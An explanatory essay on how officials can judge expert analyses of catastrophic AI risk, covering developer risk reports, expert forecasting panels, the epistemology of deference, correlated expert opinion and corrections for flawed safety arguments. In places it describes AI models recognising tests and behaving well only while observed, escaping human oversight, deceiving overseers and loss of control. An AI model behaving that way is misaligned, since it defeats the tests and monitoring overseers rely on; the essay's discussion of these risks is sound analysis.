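# When to rely on expert analyses of catastrophic AI risk

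## Who relies on AI risk analyses, and for what

An AI risk analysis is a reasoned judgement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a given harm and how bad that harm would be. It may cover one model, one company's models or the whole technology, with or without a numerical estimate. Governments, company boards and courts increasingly have to act on analyses of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm above a stated threshold, such as a million deaths or the death of a tenth of humanity. Few of them have the staff, access or time to check the reasoning.

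An official advising a minister in the autumn of 2026 on whether to restrict a new AI model might have two documents on her desk. One is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5, in which the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A model is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, users or society. The other is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

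The official can check neither the rating nor the panel's figure. The rating is based on a longer document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes with redactions, and much of the evidence behind it is internal to the company. The panel's figure concerns events up to 74 years away, so she can read the forecasters' reasons but has no outcome to compare with their forecast.

### What it is to rely on an analysis

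People rely on an analysis when they act on it without repeating its tests or reworking its argument themselves. Someone who has checked only the author's credentials is still relying on the analysis.

Reliance is not the same as agreement. A researcher who repeats Anthropic's tests and gets the same results agrees with the rating and has no need to rely on it. The official, for her part, may privately think the panel's figures much too high and still plan around them, because she gives her own opinion on the subject even less weight. Reliance also differs from trust in a person, which is an expectation of someone's competence and good faith over many occasions. One can rely on a single document from a company one distrusts, for instance when the company admits a fault that it had every reason to hide. (Security engineers use "trusted" differently again, for any part whose failure can break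 a system's security policy, whether or not it deserves trust.)

Experts who advise on AI risk often rely on information from others. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine companies heavily under it. In late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, it gave contracts to three outside organisations to help its officials spot signs of AI models escaping human oversight: METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm; EquiStamp, a company that stress-tests AI systems; and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the field. METR depends on what developers show it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August analysis for METR. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so anyone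 who relies on their review also relies on Anthropic's account of its own models. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, and made no redactions.

The more people must give up to act on an analysis, the more reliable it needs to be. A warning needs only some value to justify spending an afternoon hearing it out. Research takes money, and halting a release deprives the developer of revenue and its customers of a useful product. Something close to a halt has already happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026, when the models were already on the market.

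A rough calculation shows how the need for accuracy grows with the cost of a measure. Suppose a measure costs C and would wholly prevent a loss L, which otherwise has probability p. On average, the measure pays for itself when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If the loss is 1,000 units, a research programme that costs 1 unit is worth funding at any probability above 0.1%, while halting a release, at a cost of 50 units, is worthwhile only above 5%. (Real measures prevent only part of a loss, which raises both thresholds.) An official who relies on an estimate of 2% would fund the research and allow the release. Funding the research would still be the right decision if the estimate were nearly twenty times too high. An official who relies on an estimate of 10% would also halt the release, but that would be the wrong decision if the estimate were slightly more than twice too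 high. The decision to halt therefore needs a far more accurate estimate.

### Three kinds of analysis

Probability estimates come from individuals or from panels. Some panels collect forecasts and report the median. Others use the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how their peers reasoned and then revise their answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who put the five-year chance of catastrophe at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. An outcome qualified as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Probability estimates can be used directly in a calculation or a rule. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level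 that would normally trigger compulsory mitigation. If an agency wrote such a rule into law, a panel's estimate would determine whether mitigation was legally required, so the agency would need to be very sure of the panel.

A newspaper would also need to check how severe an event each estimate covers. The same experts gave median estimates of 2% or 10% for the death of a tenth of humanity, and 62% for an AI-driven event before 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A newspaper could print any of these figures as "the chance of an AI disaster".

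Developers' risk reports give a company's reasons for believing its own models are safe enough, rather than numbers, so the reader can at least follow the argument. Anthropic bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this last claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these particular models received, and tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they don't share a flaw. If a model can recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, that could weaken several of these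 arguments at once. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that such awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. An outsider can see that the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on how prevalent it is, and still have no way to find out.

Large groups write collective assessments to establish what a field knows. The main example for AI is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments started at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. Officials can use the report to understand the evidence, but it makes no policy recommendations.

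Bengio and colleagues report that experts are deeply divided over loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no practical way to regain it. Some experts find outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three questions on which people can differ separately. These are what future systems will be able to do, such as deceiving their overseers or carrying out long plans, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them, with what access and permissions. For example, a customer-service chatbot has fewer opportunities to undermine control than a system with broad access to a cloud-computing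 platform. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, at levels too low for loss of control, and that nobody could yet reliably determine how those abilities would scale.

This is useful to an official because two experts who both say "implausible" may mean different things. If one expects monitoring to work and the other expects AI's abilities to hit a limit, news that monitoring has failed should change only the first expert's mind. But the section on loss of control doesn't include a probability or a count of how many experts hold each view. Its evidence also goes out of date, since by the paper's own figure the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By October 2026, the evidence is more than one doubling old.

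The press has already used the passage for opposite purposes. The Irish Times quoted the split in an article about warnings from the AI frontier. A Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, cited the same assessment to show that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". Both uses are accurate, but the editorial's inference is weaker if readers take it as reassurance, because experts can fail to agree that extinction is likely without agreeing that it is unlikely. The editorial also argues that flaws in oversight and engineering were behind the recent incidents and that known security practices can fix them, and it calls for compulsory disclosure, clearer liability and government testing of high-risk models.

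### Two errors, and who pays for them

The official can act on an alarm or a reassurance that turns out to be false. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

A false alarm first harms the developer and its investors, then everyone who would have used the product, including patients if the model would have sped up medical research. It also harms officials, because people will take the next warning less seriously. Most of these harms come soon and affect parties who know they have lost something and can complain about it.

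A false reassurance harms the developer too, but most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product or saw the risk report, many of whom live outside the jurisdiction of the official who relied on it. No company could compensate them, because the damage would be many times its assets. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, argued in an interview quoted by The Irish Times that even a 1% risk of an AI takeover is too much to impose on the world to get AI's benefits sooner. The editorial in The Korea Times treats leaps into the unknown as necessary for progress. The two sides disagree about the size of the risk and about whether some people may accept it on behalf of everyone else. A better estimate of the probability would not resolve the second disagreement.

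Withholding a safe model and releasing a dangerous one are both mistakes that can go unnoticed. If a model is never released, no one sees what it would have done. A dangerous model may, by luck, do no harm for years, and each year without harm will seem to support the people who called it safe.

### Calibration and scoring rules

When there are many outcomes, we can still use them to grade forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, those she gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and so on. A scoring rule is a formula that grades stated probabilities against what happened. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, in the form used here, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave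 to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

Under both rules, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and states s expects a Brier score of p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is lowest, and therefore best, when s equals p.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether a serious accident will happen next year at each of 100 unrelated factories. Ana gives every factory 2%, Ben gives every factory 10%, and ten factories have accidents. Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score of 0.090 is only slightly better than Ana's 0.096 (lower is better). The gap is wider on the logarithmic score, 0.33 to 0.41, because it penalizes giving a very low probability to an event that happens more heavily. Calibration is only part of accuracy, since Ben's forecasts didn't distinguish the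 factories in danger from the rest. A colleague who gave 90% to the ten that had accidents and 1% to the others would have a Brier score of about 0.001.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast a single event, a global catastrophe before 2100, again at 2% and 10%, and it doesn't happen. Ana's Brier score is 0.0004 and Ben's is 0.01. Ana has the better score, though Ben may have been closer to the truth, and someone who said 0% would have beaten them both. The outcome is also very weak evidence for Ana's view, because it had a probability of 98% on her forecast and 90% on Ben's, a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. If the catastrophe does happen, the scores will come too late to help anyone choose between them.

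Verbal ratings are even harder to grade. "Low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and until the author specifies a range, readers can't tell whether the word was accurate, no matter how many outcomes they record.

### Which analysis, which decision, which alternative

The official's two documents could both be right, so asking which one to believe does not help her. Anthropic's rating covers harm from misalignment in its own current models, while the panel's figure covers disasters caused in any way by any developer's AI over 75 years.

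Which analysis a policymaker can use depends on the decision. The expert panel's risk figure is of little use in deciding whether to restrict Opus 5.5, because it does not distinguish one model from another. It is directly relevant to whether to set up a national testing institute, a decision for which a rating of a single company's models would help little.

An official also has to ask what she would rely on in place of the developer's rating. If she sets it aside, she falls back on her own impression, or on a habit such as allowing every product until it has hurt someone, which assumes a product is safe without anyone having written down or defended that assumption. She can wait, which leaves the public exposed in the meantime, or pay for a check, as the Commission has done, and then rely on the checker. A mediocre analysis may be good enough for an inexpensive step that she can reverse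 next month, but even a careful one may not justify a step she can never reverse. Her full question might be whether to rely on Anthropic's August 2026 rating to decide if Opus 5.5 may stay on sale for the next six months, rather than order an outside test that would take three months.

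## How a non-expert can judge an expert

An official who accepts Anthropic's rating of Opus 5.5 does so without having seen most of the evidence for it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that anyone who tried to think for themselves on every subject would end up less rational. The paper was replying to an old ideal of rationality that counts believing without seeing the evidence as a failing. Immanuel Kant, for example, listed "think for oneself" among three basic rules for avoiding error.

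### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig holds that B can then rationally believe the claim, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry or judge its quality, and might not understand it. B's reasons show only that A has done the work and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on one another therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

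Hardwig's main argument is that nobody has time to gather the evidence for everything they believe. If it were irrational to believe something without gathering the evidence oneself, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and the problem would get worse as the society learned more. Experts also rely on evidence gathered by others. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which physicists and technicians spent many decades of combined working time building equipment, collecting data and picking out 47 events of interest. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. A person can stop depending on any one expert by studying the subject, but someone who tried to do this for every subject would hold crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything.

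Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry, whether or not they turn out to be right. He claims that they are less likely to be mistaken only where such inquiry helps to settle the question, a condition that matters for AI. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks more generally why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all.

Anthropic's staff ran tests, so someone who relies on the company's rating is relying on people with evidence, though that evidence may be weak. It is less clear that anyone has evidence for an estimate of the probability of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody does. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Narayanan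 and Kapoor find no past cases close enough to extinction by AI and no theory that covers it, and they regard a forecaster's personal judgement without either as a guess. Their argument is persuasive for the estimate as a whole but less so for its parts. Some people know a lot about how fast AI's abilities are growing or how companies behave under competition, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones. An official can defer to experts on those parts and still have nobody to defer to on the probability that they add up to extinction.

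### Four things to look at besides numbers

Hardwig mostly asks whether a layperson may defer to experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks which of two disagreeing experts a novice should believe when she has no opinion of her own that she trusts. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

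Most statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check them. She can still observe how two experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none, she has some reason to think the first knows the subject better, even though she cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman warns that quick, fluent answers are a poor guide, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

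Much of the argument about AI risk is in ordinary language, so outsiders can follow it more easily than a dispute in particle physics. But following it has not shown them who is right, and the debate has done little to change the participants' views. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) spent months trying to persuade one another. The organisers reported that few minds changed, even though they had offered money for successful persuasion. The official can learn from such debates which premises a conclusion depends on, for example that a model does not recognise when it is being tested, but she will seldom learn whether those premises are true.

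She can find out more easily what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs, that 38% of the drugs deserved an unfavourable verdict, that the nonprofit reports were always right and that the company reports never condemned a good drug. The company reports would then have approved 33 of every 38 bad drugs, and their approval would be only 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one. A company report that condemned a drug would be conclusive. (If companies choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, the real bias is smaller than this.)

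Anthropic earns money from Opus 5.5, so the official should give its "low" rating less weight than the same rating from a body with no stake in the result, and give more weight to any fault the company admits. People who warn about AI have interests too. Goldman notes that a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its findings to attract funding. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a sign of commitment. They give reasons to expect an upward bias but don't measure its size. After discounting both sides for their interests, the official can still use statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as a safety researcher's report that a feared ability failed to appear.

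Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can check a prediction once its date has passed. Almost nobody in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who gets many such predictions right must have knowledge or methods that others lack, particularly if each question had so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely. There are no such outcomes to check for AI catastrophe. There are records of shorter-range forecasts, but an official who uses them has to assume that skill at predicting next year's events carries over to rare disasters decades away.

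Evidence from third parties is also weaker for catastrophic AI risk. Degrees, prizes and references are appraisals by other experts, and Goldman traces their value back to people whose competence someone has verified. For example, a surgeon's opinion of her trainees is worth having if her own patients recover. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can build and study AI models, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how likely those models are to kill a million people, because no examiner has seen a candidate do that successfully. People also disagree about which specialists should count as experts on AI risk.

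### Why head counts mislead

An official who learns little from these four sources may want to count the experts on each side. Whether that helps depends on how the experts came to agree.

An opinion's likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would give it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the expert would give it if the claim is false. To update on the opinion, the official multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Suppose experts X and Y both assert a claim H. Their joint ratio is

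[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X, not-H)]

where P(Y | X, H) is the probability that Y asserts H given that X has done so and H is true. If Y repeats whatever X says, both of Y's terms equal 1 and Y drops out of the calculation. Goldman shows that the same happens if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, so long as the figure is the same whether H is true or false. Y adds evidence only by being more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

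Suppose ten experts sign a letter warning that a model is dangerous, and each is three times as likely to give that warning if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, say 60% against 20%. If their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed (conditional independence), the ten warnings have a combined likelihood ratio of 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. An official who initially put the chance of danger at 1% would raise it to more than 99.8%. But if nine of the ten copied the first, the ratio is 3 to 1 and she should raise it only to about 2.9%, even though she sees the same ten signatures.

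Real experts mostly fall somewhere in between. Suppose n experts each give a numerical estimate, their errors all have variance s², and the average correlation between any two experts' errors is r. The error of their average then has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding people soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth less than two independent experts.

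MIT's Delphi study had 272 experts. If the average correlation between their errors were, hypothetically, 0.1, their answers would be about as informative as those of ten independent experts. If it were 0.5, the equivalent would be about two. The participants saw their peers' reasoning before revising their answers, which may have made their errors more alike and may also have improved each answer. Goldman allows that someone adds some evidence by agreeing with a colleague after hearing the colleague's reasons and looking for objections the colleague missed, since a bad argument might have failed that inspection. METR could have caught a flaw in Anthropic's reasoning this way when it reviewed the company's risk report, but probably not a mistake in the underlying test results.

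The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Goldman's view seems safer for AI risk, where experts on both sides draw on the same few tests and company disclosures. It also means a minority can have the stronger case. With the likelihood ratio of 3 used above, three independent experts on one side give 27 to 1, while ten on the other side who all took their view from one source give 3 to 1 the other way, so the official should favour the three by 9 to 1.

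To estimate how independently a group of experts reached their views, a non-expert can ask each of them what they read, whether they settled on an answer before hearing the others, and what they would have concluded if the best-known study had produced different results. A survey that reports only a median doesn't include this information.

### Anderson's tests of conduct

Goldman ended his paper with a mixed verdict on how well novices can judge experts. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientists' trustworthiness well enough for democratic purposes, by assessing their expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", and then checking whether the trustworthy ones agree.

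She ranks expertise in seven levels. From lowest to highest, they are laypeople, people with a science degree in a distant subject, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field in question, those who actively publish in it, those whose work other specialists build on, and the field's leaders. The weight given to a person's view should rise steeply over the top three levels. Someone's honesty is in doubt if they have a conflict of interest, have a record of faking or plagiarising work, or habitually select data misleadingly or misrepresent opponents.

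The tests of responsibility add most to Goldman's list, because they concern how experts treat their critics, which is often public. Experts should lose credibility if they avoid peer review, withhold data or methods without good reason, or take a claim to the press before making the case to specialists. They should also lose credibility if they keep repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted without answering the refutation, which Anderson calls "dialogic irrationality". In her example, a denier of evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. If the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have been false but would have passed the test, which concerns only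 whether a reply addresses the refutation. The test therefore catches only crude offenders, and anyone who can produce a relevant-sounding reply will pass it.

Anderson applied her criteria to climate change, starting with a Google search and the Wikipedia articles it led to. Through these she found a 2004 survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted or assumed that humans are warming the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Her ladder is harder to use for AI risk because specialists disagree about which field the top rungs belong to. Under her test of responsibility, the redactions in Anthropic's risk report count against the company only if it has no good reason for them. Security might be a good reason, but the official cannot judge that without seeing the redacted text. Few people with a high-school education could tell whether a published method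 is detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test.

The larger obstacle is the lack of consensus. Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts even when a handful dissent, and to suspend judgement until one exists. Bengio and colleagues found experts deeply divided over loss of control, so Anderson's advice on that question is to suspend judgement. Hardwig gives similar advice but adds that a person who cannot suspend belief will have to form one on "some admittedly nonrational basis". An official deciding whether Opus 5.5 should stay on sale can suspend judgement about the risk, but she still has to choose a policy, and neither philosopher explains how to do that without a settled belief.

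### How far to defer

Epistemic modesty often means giving heavy weight to what better-informed people think, even against one's own impression of the arguments. Suppose the official reads the case for catastrophic risk and finds it far-fetched. Some people who know more than she does and have studied it for longer find it convincing. Her impression is one more opinion, a poorly informed one that may change with whatever she reads next. Hardwig would let her put her objection to the experts but have them decide whether it succeeds, since only they can tell what it would imply. If they reject it, she may have to accept that the objection is bad even though it still looks good to her.

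Hardwig recognises grounds for refusing to defer, because an expert may be biased, lying, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure from the field. He thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. People can also doubt that they should defer without suspecting any expert of these faults. The blog Rationally Speaking (2010) accepted that human-caused climate change is quite likely real and that peer criticism can usually check research within a field, but doubted that non-experts should in general defer to the field's consensus. Goldman's discussion of bias gives one reason for this doubt. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, no colleague is likely to challenge it, so agreement within the field is weak evidence for it.

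The official may also be the better judge of some parts of the AI question. Someone who has spent twenty years regulating companies may know more than a machine-learning researcher about who will deploy a model and with what permissions. Anderson likewise holds that scientists have no special authority on questions of value, such as how much risk one group may impose on another.

Deference also deprives other people of independent judgements. If a minister's ten advisers all adopt the experts' view before speaking, the minister learns no more from all ten than from the first. Advisers can avoid this by reporting both what they would think from the arguments alone and what they think after taking other people's opinions into account. The minister can then pool the first judgements as evidence and act on something closer to the second.

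The official still has to decide whom to defer to, and she cannot do that without some view of the subject. Hardwig admits that a layperson who cannot assess someone's reasons is badly placed to tell whether that person is an expert. She can ask one expert to recommend another, but then she is relying on the first expert's recommendation. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. To choose between the two groups, she has to assume either that knowledge of the technology matters most or that general forecasting skill does.

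Sometimes she can avoid choosing. Both medians fall between the thresholds in the earlier example, 0.1% for funding research and 5% for halting a release, so either would lead her to fund the research and allow the release. She would have to choose only if a measure's threshold fell between the two medians, or if she gave particular weight to the most worried quarter of AI experts, whose estimates were 12% or more.

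### Justifying restrictions to those who pay for them

When an official relies on a forecast to restrict a model, other people bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this calls for a higher standard than private decisions do. A company may act on any forecast it likes, but a government must be able to explain the forecast to the public, and it needs that explanation from the forecaster. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would lose out now because of a speculative future risk.

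For the same reason, they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. They think that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI development, and that governments should reject such restrictions and choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Anderson argues that policies based on science citizens cannot follow are still legitimate if citizens can judge which scientists to trust and whether the trustworthy ones agree. On this view, an official can justify using a forecast by explaining why she relied on its source, without explaining the forecast from first principles. The public can then examine her explanation. Because Anderson's argument requires a consensus, it would support a restriction based on test results that specialists on all sides accept, but not one based on a disputed probability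 of extinction.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a different objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, likely to increase it. The reader asks why policies must do good if the risk is negligible but need not do good if it is high. In the earlier example, an official who allows a release acts as if the probability of disaster were below 5%, even if she never writes down a number.

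The principle about freedom also leaves out the risk that allowing a release imposes on people. The belief that a model is safe enough to release can be as controversial as the belief that it is too dangerous. If the state owes reasons to everyone its decisions put at risk, it has to justify allowing a release as well as preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government does more to the people it coerces than to those it fails to protect. Many people accept that distinction, but it is a claim about what governments owe their citizens, and better forecasts would not settle it.

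Their demand is most convincing against a severe restriction that rests only on a single number. If the official wants developers to admit outside testers before a release, she can point out that a company has a conflict of interest when it rates its own product. She doesn't need an estimate of the chance of extinction to justify that rule. But to ban open models, she would have to tell the people who use them how likely and how bad the harm is, and why she trusted her source.

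## Allowing for errors in the analysis and for the size of the stakes

Honest and well-qualified experts still make mistakes, so an official who relies on an estimate has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. This matters most when the estimate is very low, because a small chance of error can be far larger than the risk the expert reports.

### What a very low estimate leaves out

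Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to make the allowance. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument in a safety report is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the catastrophe could happen in either case, so

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

The reader wants to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe, but the report gives only P(X | A), the probability if its argument is sound. This is because no author can fully account, within an argument, for the chance that the argument itself is flawed.

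In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The reader should put the risk at just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Reports that call a catastrophe impossible need the same correction, because their arguments could also be flawed.

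A one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since journals retract a paper only if somebody notices the flaw.

The table applies the formula to four estimates, first with the doubts in the example and then with larger ones.

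| Estimate if the argument is sound | Corrected: 0.1% chance of a flaw, 0.1% risk if flawed | Corrected: 10% chance of a flaw, 1% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a million | 0.1% |
| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The correction greatly raises the lowest estimates and barely changes the estimate of 5%, so it matters most for reassuring analyses. An estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so nearly any doubt about the analysis will raise it. Doubt usually lowers very high estimates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as treating the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as almost certain doom. Suppose a reader hears an estimate of 99%, thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and would put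 the risk at 10% if it were. She should lower the estimate to about 72%.

The method's weakness is that a corrected figure may depend almost entirely on the reader's guesses. In the example, one in a million is the product of two guesses, and the report's own calculation hardly affects it. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X | not-A) is the hardest term to estimate, and suggest asking instead how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, they supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed then had to be below 0.15%, and they thought anyone claiming a figure that low needed a further argument for it.

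### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely an argument is to be sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the background science, the model applies it to the case in hand, and the calculations turn the model into a number. If T and M mean that the theory and model are accurate enough for the purpose, and C that the calculations are correct, then

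P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

on the assumption that slips in calculation are unrelated to the other two. With chances of 99% for the theory, 95% for the model and 99% for the calculations, the argument has a 93% chance of being sound and a 7% chance of being flawed.

Ord and colleagues give examples of analyses that failed in their theory, their model or their calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it, which was a failure of theory. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Hospital staff,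 who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Ord and colleagues think that risk analysts do better, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one-in-1,000 chance of error for each simple calculation.

Anthropic's rating of Opus 5.5 depends more on an assumption about how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use than on arithmetic. Checking the arithmetic would therefore do little to confirm the rating, and if the assumption were false, someone could repeat every test correctly without discovering it.

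### The strangelet estimate

Ord and colleagues' main example is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States around 2000. Some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, which physicists did not expect, one might absorb ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

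Physicists usually answer fears about colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noted that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, while one made in a head-on collision at RHIC might be slow enough to survive. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in the gas that forms stars, and later destroy the stars in explosions much like supernovae. Since a typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, they could set an upper limit on how often collisions make strangelets, which for RHIC came to about two chances in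 a billion per year.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the reported limit of two in a billion. The Earth would very probably survive even if the argument contained an error, so the probability of disaster is lower than 0.3%. But a reader can adopt the reported limit only if she is confident that the risk would be below about one in a million even if the argument failed.

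Dar and colleagues also misread their own result, concluding that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that their limit allowed for a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. At the limit of two in a billion per year, RHIC would produce one dangerous strangelet on average in 500 million years.

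Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) published a different criticism in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, about five years after RHIC began running. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival does not show that catastrophes are rare. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in the argument for RHIC's safety, but it probably weakens the strangelet estimate less than they imply. Tegmark and Bostrom accept that other planets and very old stars are still good evidence, because most of them could have been destroyed without killing anyone on Earth. The flaw matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and give no warning.

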